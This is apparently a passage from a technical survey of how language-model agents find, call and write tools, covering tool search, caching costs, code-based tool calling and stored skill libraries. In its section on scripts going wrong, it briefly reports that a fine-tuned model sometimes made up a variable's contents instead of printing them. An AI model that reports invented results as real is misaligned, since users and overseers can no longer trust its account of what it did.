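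SING, a system by Shi and colleagues, tries to improve what the model searches. Its catalogue has 7,471 tools from 779 MCP servers. For each tool, a language model invents requests that the tool could serve, extends some into tasks that need several tools, and reduces them to short phrases with a verb and an object. A graph links these phrases, called intentions, to tools. It also links tools to their servers and to other tools that occur in the same task.

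When the agent needs a tool, the software finds intentions similar to the current subtask and simulates a random walk along the links that regularly returns to its starting points. Tools and servers that the walk reaches often get high scores, which the software combines with ordinary text similarity. A search can therefore find a tool whose description has little in common with the query, if that tool is often used with one that matches. For example, an agent finding the distance between two national parks may need one tool that returns coordinates and another that calculates the distance.

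On the MCP-Universe benchmark, the agent's success rate was 45.1% with SING and 35.0% with MCP-Zero. SING's result was also higher than the 40.3% the agent achieved when given only the servers listed as correct, perhaps because SING shows it fewer irrelevant tools. On MCP-Atlas, the agent scored 40.2% with SING, 34.0% with MCP-Zero and 65.2% with the listed servers. SING's top five servers included all the listed ones for only 5.4% of MCP-Atlas tasks, but the agent could still complete many of the remaining tasks, probably because unlisted servers could do the same job.

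SING also cut the tool definitions in the context by 99.8%, from 693,574 tokens to 1,298 on average. All these search methods save most of the tokens, so they differ mainly in how often they find the right tools.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions

Both companies now offer tool search to developers. In Anthropic's version, a question about the weather in San Francisco could lead to the following steps.

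1. The developer's application sends the question with the definitions of all the tools, and marks those that should stay out of the context as deferred. A request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools.
2. The model's context initially contains only the search tool and any tools that the developer didn't defer.
3. The model writes a search. Depending on the variant that the developer chose, this is either a pattern such as `.*weather.*`, which matches any text containing that word, or keywords for BM25.
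4. Anthropic's software compares the search with the tools' names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions. By default it returns up to five matches, but the model can set a different limit.
5. The software puts the full definitions of these tools into the context.
6. The model calls `get_weather`, and the application runs it as usual.

The definitions stay in the conversation, so the model can use the same tool later without another search. If a search finds no match, it returns an empty list, and the model can search again with different words.

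OpenAI's *Tool search*, a guide for developers, recommends arranging tools in groups and describing each group. A request for a customer's open orders could go like this:

1. The model sees the name and description of a group called `crm`, which contains tools for customer and order records, but not the deferred tools inside it.
2. It asks to load that group.
3. OpenAI's software adds the definition of the deferred tool `list_open_orders` to the context.
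4. The model calls the tool with the customer's number.

A whole MCP server can also be a group. If a deferred tool doesn't belong to a group, the model still receives its name and description, so deferring it omits little more than its list of arguments. OpenAI suggests keeping each group to fewer than ten tools.

OpenAI also lets the developer's application run the search. The model describes the tool it needs, such as one that gives an order's delivery time, and then ends its response. The application can search its own database, check which tools the customer is allowed to use, and send back the definition of `get_shipping_eta`, even if that tool wasn't in the original request. OpenAI tells developers to check such definitions carefully and provide only those they trust.

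Anthropic reports that its tool search typically reduces the tokens used for tool definitions by more than 85%, which would cut the 55,000 tokens in its example to at most about 8,000. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026) reports that tool search reduced total token use by 47% on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with 36 servers, with the same accuracy as when the model had every tool definition in its context.

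The second percentage is smaller mainly because it is measured against all tokens, including the conversation, the tool results and the model's output. If definitions make up a share $f$ of all tokens and search removes 85% of the definition tokens, the total falls by $0.85f$. A total saving of 47% would then mean that definitions had made up about 55% of all tokens.

### Why new definitions go at the end

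The discount for prompt caching applies only up to the first changed token, because the model's processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it. The position of a new definition therefore greatly affects the cost.

Suppose the context already contains $H$ tokens, the search loads $D$ tokens of new definitions, and a cached token costs a fraction $r$ of the full price. If the definitions go at the start, the provider has to process everything again. The cost of the next request's input, in full-price tokens, is

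$$C_{\text{start}} = H + D \qquad \text{or} \qquad C_{\text{end}} = rH + D,$$

depending on where the definitions go. GPT-5.4 launched at a price of \$2.50 per million input tokens and \$0.25 for cached ones, so $r = 0.1$. With 50,000 tokens in the context and 1,000 tokens of new definitions, the request costs as much as 51,000 full-price tokens in the first case and 6,000 in the second, or about 12.8 cents and 1.5 cents.

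Both companies therefore leave the beginning of the prompt unchanged. OpenAI adds new definitions at the end of the context, and Anthropic inserts them in the conversation at the point where the model found them. Removing a tool still breaks the cache. If a developer deletes a definition that the model loaded earlier, OpenAI's software has to reprocess everything after that point.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* describes another way to keep the prompt stable. The application always sends the same list of tools, and a separate setting specifies which ones the model may currently call. A shop could include its refund tool from the start but allow it only after the customer logs in. This preserves the cache but doesn't shorten the list.

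One of Gaurav and colleagues' designs also kept the prompt stable. The agent had four permanent tools and used one of them, `call_tool`, to run any tool in the catalogue, so its tool list never changed. But the agent handled this indirect method badly in long conversations. In the commercial versions, the model can call a loaded tool directly by name, and the earlier part of the prompt stays in the cache.

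### What is still fixed

Tool search drops condition 2, that the model knows all its tools. If $T_t$ is again the set of tools that the harness will run at step $t$, and $K_t$ the set that the model knows, then a search that loads the tools $S_t$ gives

$$K_{t+1} = K_t \cup S_t.$$

When the company runs the search, $S_t$ can contain only tools from the request, so the search gradually shows the model more of $T$ without changing it. Conditions 1 and 3 still hold, even for a list of 10,000 tools compared with Toolformer's five, because somebody chose the full list before the task and it doesn't change. Anthropic also lets developers write their own search method, but the request must already define every tool it finds, so $T$ is still fixed.

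OpenAI's application-run search can add to $T$ as well as $K$, which removes condition 3. It also removes condition 1 if the application searches a catalogue that other people can extend. A tool published a minute ago could then become available during the task, which brings back the problem that nobody may have checked the tool or its description.

All of these systems keep one tool fixed, the search tool, because the model needs it to find any others. Anthropic's service rejects a request in which every tool is deferred. ReAct similarly had a permanent `search` action, which could retrieve any page from Wikipedia, while tool search retrieves tools.

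### Where searches fail

Zhang compared several ways to find all the tools a request needs. AnyTool has a language model search down from categories to individual tools. COLT is a retriever that Zhang trained on 75 to 90 requests from each benchmark, labeled with the correct tools. The table shows how often the first 16 results contained every tool the request needed.

| Method | Model calls per request | AppWorld | MCP-Bench |
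|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| Standard embedding model | 0 | 2.0% | 27.2% |
| Request split into parts, then embeddings | 1 | 3.5% | 35.9% |
| MCP-Zero's matching method | 1 | 0.0% | 24.3% |
| Graph of links between tools | 0 | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| AnyTool | 31 to 38 (median) | 30.1% | 39.8% |
| COLT | 0 | 32.8% | 58.3% |

These are poor results for catalogues of 456 and 257 tools. But they measure a search from the opening request alone, and most AppWorld requests need about six tools. MCP-Zero, for example, could search only once, and its matching software received only the servers' names, without descriptions. The results show how hard it is to find every tool at the start, but they are weaker evidence about a model that can keep searching.

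The two best methods fail for different reasons. Of the AppWorld tools that COLT missed, 58% ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer list would have included them. AnyTool usually found the tool named in the request but stopped before finding the others needed to supply that tool's input. This was the main problem in 162 of its 241 incomplete AppWorld results. In AppWorld, the missing tool may be the one that logs in to an app. An agent that can search during the task might recover, since it can use an error message about a missing login to decide what to look for next.

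AnyTool's thoroughness also makes it slow, at about five minutes per request. COLT makes no model calls. Dynamic ReAct's searches take much less computation than AnyTool's, but still add at least two model calls whenever the agent needs a new tool.

Poor descriptions make tools harder to find as well as harder to use. Gaurav and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 add likely uses to the tool descriptions in their catalogue before the software computed the vectors. Together with a better embedding model, this raised top-five accuracy from 40% to 60%. Before these changes, a search for "send email" returned mostly marketing tools from one company, and the Outlook tool wasn't in the top ten. Afterwards, the tools for Outlook, Gmail and another email service were in the top five. Such additions can't be reliable if the original description is wrong or missing, as it is for many public MCP tools.

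The model may also fail to search because it has no sign that a useful tool exists. OpenAI's group names hint at what is available, and Anthropic recommends listing the categories of tools in the developer's instructions. But when Gaurav and colleagues listed application names in the prompt, the agent loaded tools from those applications unnecessarily. When a user asked for a table comparing project-management software, it loaded tools for the services Airtable and Coda, although the user hadn't asked to store the table anywhere.

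Shi and colleagues had a language model identify the main cause of each failure on MCP-Atlas. With the full catalogue, it attributed 156 of MCP-Zero's 329 failures and 91 of SING's 299 to bad search results. SING had 65 fewer search failures but only 30 fewer failures overall. Many tasks failed after a successful search, for example because the agent passed the wrong arguments or misread a result.

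### When a short fixed list is better

Anthropic recommends ordinary tool calling when there are fewer than ten tools, when every request uses all of them, or when the definitions are very short. Searching for tools saves little in these cases. For example, eight tool definitions of 200 tokens each total 1,600 tokens. Over 20 steps with caching, they cost as much as 4,640 full-price tokens, or about 1.2 cents at GPT-5.4's launch price. A search can save only part of that, and it adds a delay and may miss the right tool, as in Fei and colleagues' test with few tools.

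A fixed list can also make sense for larger sets of tools if the model handles them well. The full AppWorld catalogue takes up about 65,000 tokens, which fits easily into a current model's context. The agent would have to process those tokens at every step, but a search could no longer cause a failure by leaving out the login tool. Developers can also check a fixed list of narrow tools before use, which matters most when the tools can spend money or delete data.

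Many systems need a few common tools all the time and hundreds of others only occasionally. Gaurav and colleagues found that their agent kept searching for specialised financial tools when a general web search would do, so they kept web search and a table-creation tool permanently available. Anthropic suggests keeping the three to five most frequently used tools loaded and deferring the rest. OpenAI generally advises against mixing loaded and deferred tools in its service for running agents, and recommends that developers compare success rates, token use and speed on typical requests before they choose.

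## Acting through code, and tools the model writes itself

Tool search keeps most of a large catalogue out of the context. A harness can also keep the tool list short by offering one general tool, such as a Python interpreter or a shell, and letting the model write programs for it. A program can combine several functions, repeat a step for every row of a table or read documentation from a file. If the harness saves the program under a name, the model can call it later as a tool.

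### Code in place of JSON

In function calling, the model writes each call as JSON. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which the model writes Python instead and each tool is a Python function. The harness runs the code, and the printed output or error message becomes the next observation. This is ReAct's loop with a program as the action. PAL's models also wrote Python, but each program ran only once and its output never returned to the model.

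Code can store one function's result in a variable, pass it to another function, and use loops and conditions to decide which calls to make. Models also learn Python from the public code in their training data. A 7-billion-parameter model that Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for CodeAct imported Pandas, a library for working with tables, without any description or example of it. The model's knowledge of Pandas was in its weights, like Toolformer's knowledge of its five tools. A company's own functions still need a description that the model can read.

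The experiments covered 17 models. One experiment used API-Bank tasks that need only a single call, so loops and variables couldn't help. Python was the best format for eight models, but GPT-4 Turbo got 82.7% of the calls right in JSON and 76.7% in Python. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that companies had trained their commercial models to write JSON.

The other experiment used 82 new tasks, most of which need several tools, in areas such as travel planning and finance. The models were given no examples to imitate and had at most ten turns.

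| Model | Completed with Python | With JSON | With plain text | Average turns, Python | Average turns, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 56.1% | 45.1% | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 9.1 | 9.8 |

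Python was best for 12 of the 17 models, including two ties. With GPT-4 Turbo, Python beat plain text by 20.7 points. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points with 82 tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Six of the eight open models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks in every format, so their results are nearly useless for the comparison. The experiment allowed only one JSON call per turn. Current services let a model make several in one response, which would remove part of Python's advantage.

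### Twenty calls or one script

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a guide for developers, gives the example of checking which of 20 employees have exceeded their budgets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the request names the employees and sets a limit of $5,000 each. For each employee, a tool called `get_expenses` returns 100 expense items, which take up 2,000 tokens.

In a ReAct loop, the model calls the tool for one employee, reads the items, adds them up in a thought and moves on to the next. After 20 calls it writes the answer, so the task takes 21 model steps. The results put 40,000 tokens into the context. The harness sends the whole context at every step, so the model processes the first result 20 times, the second 19 times, and so on. For $n$ results of $m$ tokens, the total is

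$$m \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2} = 2{,}000 \times 210 = 420{,}000$$

tokens. If a cached token costs a tenth of the full price, this is as expensive as 78,000 full-price tokens.

With an interpreter, the model can put the 20 names in a list called `employees` and write this:

```python
over = []
for name in employees:
    items = get_expenses(name)
    total = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if total > 5000:
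        over.append((name, total))
print(over)
```

The tool still runs 20 times, but its results go to the program instead of the context. If three employees are over the limit, only their names and totals enter the context, perhaps 40 tokens, and the model writes its answer in the second step. The table also includes a version in which the model makes all 20 direct calls in one response, which is possible here because no call depends on another's result.

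| | ReAct loop | 20 direct calls in one response | One script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model steps | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Result tokens added to the context | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40 |
| Result tokens processed over all steps | 420,000 | 40,000 | 40 |

Making the calls together saves as many steps as the script does, but only the script keeps the expense items out of the context. The script also adds the amounts exactly, while a model adding 100 amounts without code might make a mistake.

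The drawback is that the model never sees the items. If the company's database records refunds as positive amounts, the script counts them as spending. A model that read the items might notice the mistake, but the three printed totals don't show it.

A script also can't replace steps where the model has to read one result before choosing the next call, as it did for the later searches in ReAct's Colorado example.

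### Calling tools from code in commercial systems

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposes presenting tools to the model as files. The harness creates a folder for each MCP server and a file for each of its tools. The model lists the folders, opens a file such as `getDocument.ts` to see what arguments the tool takes, and then writes a program that calls it. In Anthropic's example, this approach reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. Browsing these files does the same job as tool search, but with ordinary file commands.

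Programs can also move data that the model doesn't need to read. Suppose a user asks the model to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive to a customer record. With direct calls, the first tool returns the transcript into the model's context, and the model has to write it out again as an argument to the second. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make copying errors. A program passes the transcript straight from one tool to the other.

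Willison (2025) went further in *Code execution with MCP*, a blog post of 4 November about Anthropic's article. Willison reported no longer using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries achieved the same goals more effectively.

Anthropic soon let models call tools from code in its service for developers. *Anthropic Programmatic Tool Calling*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to models, lists the feature as a public beta with the version date 20 November 2025. The model's Python program runs in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's computers. When the program calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses while the developer's application runs the tool and sends back the result. Only the program's final output reaches the model.

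OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar service that uses JavaScript. Its programs have no direct network access and cannot install packages, so they can affect the outside world only through the tools in the request. OpenAI turns the feature on by default in its service for running agents.

How much this saves depends on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic found that calling tools from code reduced billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On benchmarks of difficult web research, it improved performance by an average of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. But on τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test, it left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more, because each turn needs only one or two calls and the model has to write a script that saves nothing.

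OpenAI accordingly recommends direct calls for single lookups and for searches where the model should judge each result. It also recommends them for actions that need approval, because one program can contain many actions and a person should be able to see what they are approving.

### Programs that the model keeps

The script for checking expenses would be useful again next month. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent that saved the programs it wrote. The agent played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make objects from them.

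GPT-4 proposed a task, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote a JavaScript program for it using basic game functions supplied by the researchers. The harness ran the program and returned any errors and messages from the game, and GPT-4 revised the code. GPT-4, given a separate prompt, also judged from the state of the game whether the task was complete. Once it was, the harness saved the program in a skill library. If the task was still incomplete after four rounds, the agent moved on to another. For each new task, the harness retrieved the five skills whose descriptions matched best, and new programs could call them.

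Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the library by putting the agent into a new world with no items and giving it four new tasks. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds it needed.

| Task | With the skill library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one of three attempts failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library, so the library mainly made it faster. AutoGPT, another agent program, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library, so the skills were of some use outside Voyager. A version of ReAct completed none of the tasks, but it also lacked Voyager's division of each task into subgoals. All these numbers are rough because each task was attempted only three times.

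Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, used stored programs to save money. GPT-4 was given three solved problems of one type and wrote a general Python function for them. For scheduling a meeting, for example, the function found the times when everyone was free. GPT-4 then turned three more problems into calls to test the function. The harness stored the function with these calls as examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model, which only had to write the correct call for each new problem.

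On six types of problem, this pair of models did about as well as GPT-4 in both roles, at a much lower cost. If making the tool costs $M$, and a problem costs $b$ with the expensive model and $s$ with the cheap model and the tool, the tool pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{M}{b - s}$$

problems. A tool that solves only one problem is therefore a waste of money. The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) notes that each of these problem types needed just one function, which limited the difficulty. On more varied problems, a system called CREATOR kept making similar tools for individual examples.

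### A library that grows during the work

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues introduced Test-Time Tool Evolution, a method for solving scientific problems that need calculations. They wanted it to make tools on demand without filling the library with single-use functions.

1. A model splits the problem into operations, such as a unit conversion and the use of a gas law.
2. For each operation, software searches the library for a function with a similar description. If the best match scores above a threshold, the system uses that function.
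3. Otherwise, the model writes a new function. The system checks its syntax, runs it and tests whether the result makes scientific sense.
4. The model splits a function that passes into smaller ones that other problems might need.
5. The system adds each small function to the library unless its similarity to an existing one is above 0.8. When the library exceeds 500 functions, the system removes those it has rarely used.
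6. The system runs the chosen functions and produces the answer.

If the model can't write a working function, the system uses ordinary reasoning or a one-off program instead. The table shows percent accuracy on three sets of scientific problems with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The third row shows the best of three earlier systems that use or create tools.

| Method | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
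| Reasoning in text | 27 | 18 | 33 |
| A one-off program for each problem | 31 | 21 | 36 |
| Best earlier tool system | 37 | 24 | 56 |
| Test-Time Tool Evolution | 45 | 30 | 62 |

The gain over one-off programs is large, but it doesn't show that keeping the functions helped. The full method also divides problems into operations and checks its code, and Lu and colleagues report no version that does both but discards the functions. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, and a stronger one might write correct one-off programs much more often.

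On SciEvo, the system reused 99% of its functions at least once and 41% at least ten times, compared with 17% and 2% for CREATOR. SciEvo favors the system, though, because Lu and colleagues created its 925 tools by running their own system on scientific questions. On SciEval, the reuse rates were 48% and 5%.

They also started the system with a library for materials science and gave it chemistry problems. Accuracy was 53.5% without tools, 56.1% with that library alone and 59.5% when the system could add functions. It reused only 24% of the new functions, so most were in effect one-off programs.

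### Skills stored as files

Commercial agents now keep reusable procedures in folders. Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in an article dated 16 October 2025. A skill is a folder with a main file named `SKILL.md`, and it can contain instructions, scripts and other files. People can write skills, and so can a model with access to a file system, by saving a working program and adding a `SKILL.md` file that explains it. OpenAI lets developers upload skills in numbered versions for use with its shell tool, and its agents look for skills in particular folders.

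The agent can read a skill's files when a task needs them, so a large collection doesn't have to fill the context. The expenses script could become a skill with a note on how the database records refunds. That note may be more useful than the code, which a current model could easily write again.

### Using a tool and thinking of one

Voyager and Test-Time Tool Evolution both make tool-writing part of the procedure. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, published in July 2026, studied whether models make or look for a tool when nobody tells them to. They divide the chance of success, $S$, into parts:

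$$S = C R E + G$$

$C$ is the chance that the agent obtains the parts for a tool, $R$ the chance that it then builds the tool, and $E$ the chance that it completes the task after building it. $G$ is the chance that it succeeds without the tool. A model's overall success rate can rise even if $R$ falls. In an invented example, a small model with $C = 0.8$, $R = 0.6$, $E = 0.7$ and $G = 0.2$ succeeds 54% of the time. A larger model with $C = 0.95$, $R = 0.3$, $E = 0.95$ and $G = 0.55$ succeeds 82% of the time, although it builds the tool half as often when it has the parts.

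One of their tests is a text game with nine to eleven locked doors. Examining a door produces a random key and a part. The agent can go on examining doors until it has every key, or it can combine the right two parts into a machine that makes any key. With ten doors, collecting keys takes 39 actions on average, and the agent has 47. All objects have random one-letter names, so the model can't rely on what it knows from other games. (In Voyager, GPT-4 already knew how Minecraft works.)

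Larger models generally opened all the doors more often. But Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the difference was in $R$. Both models could obtain the parts and use the machine.

In the other test, Qwen models get a long division problem and between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names, one of which returns the answer. In one version, the models are also told that exactly one tool can solve the problem. The table shows how often models from the Qwen3.5 family found that tool.

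| Model size | Told only that the tools exist | Told that one tool works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 29% | 42% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 28% |
| 9 billion | 5% | 24% |
| 27 billion | 2% | 60% |

The largest model solved 157 of 180 problems by hand, so it had little reason to try tools that might do nothing, and its 2% is hardly a failure. An older model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, shows the problem better. It solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet it found the right tool only 6% of the time. This rose to 85% when the prompt mentioned that one tool worked.

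Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues conclude that models misjudge when they need a tool. Real tools have informative names and descriptions, which should reduce the problem in practice. The division test also included no Claude models. But the results suggest that a developer who wants an agent to build and reuse tools should tell it to do so.

### When scripts and stored tools go wrong

If a direct call fails, the model receives the error before it does anything else, but a script can fail halfway through a series of actions. Suppose a script meant to send 20 emails stops with an error at the twelfth. If the model corrects the error and runs the whole script again, the first 11 people get the email twice. OpenAI recommends designing tools so that repeating a call does no further harm, and telling the model not to perform actions like sending email from a program.

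Slow tools cause similar trouble in Anthropic's service, where a program gets a timeout error if a result doesn't arrive within about four minutes. The model typically tries the call again, although the first one may still be running. The service also doesn't allow strict mode with calls from code, so developers lose the guarantee that every call fits the tool's schema.

The model can also be wrong about what a script did, even when the script finishes without an error. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that their model sometimes made up a variable's contents instead of printing them. Because tool results are text, a carelessly written program may also run part of a result as code. For this reason, Anthropic warns developers to check results from outside sources.

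If a saved program contains a mistake, every later program that calls it inherits the mistake. A function that gives the wrong answer to one problem in five still has a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of passing three tests, the number Cai and colleagues used. Voyager's check relied on GPT-4's judgment, which could also be wrong.

Duplicates are also hard to avoid. Lu and colleagues' system rejects functions that closely match existing ones. A lower similarity threshold would catch more duplicates but would also reject more distinct functions. Even the current threshold could exclude a useful function whose code differs from an existing one only by a sign.

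All these systems need an isolated place to run code, usually called a sandbox, because nobody has read the program before it runs. A sandbox can limit a program's time, memory, files and network access. But if the program can call a tool that changes bookings, it can change real bookings from inside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, including calls from programs that OpenAI runs.

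### Is the tool set still fixed?

Even if an agent's only tool is a Python interpreter, there is no practical limit to the number of different programs the model could write with it. Those programs can use anything the interpreter can reach, including the language itself, the installed libraries and any connected functions.

This can reasonably be called a fixed tool set, since an interpreter on its own meets the first three conditions. Saving a program doesn't obviously change that, because the program was already in $P(B)$ and the model could have written it again. For example, Voyager's skills are all written in JavaScript using the game functions that Wang, Xie and colleagues supplied.

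The case against is that meeting the conditions no longer means the model's possible actions can be listed in advance. Yao and colleagues could list everything their model could do to Wikipedia, but nobody can list $P(B)$ or test all of it beforehand. The model is told that it has an interpreter, but it has to try programs to find out which ones work. Saved programs also make a practical difference, since Voyager progressed faster with its library than without it. Once the harness offers saved programs by name, conditions 1 and 3 fail even on a strict reading.

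The contents of $B$ matter more than the length of the list. OpenAI's JavaScript runtime and a shell with an open internet connection each appear to the model as a single tool. In the runtime, $B$ stays the same while a program runs, because the program can't install packages or reach the network by itself. In the shell, the model can download and run a program that the designer has never heard of.
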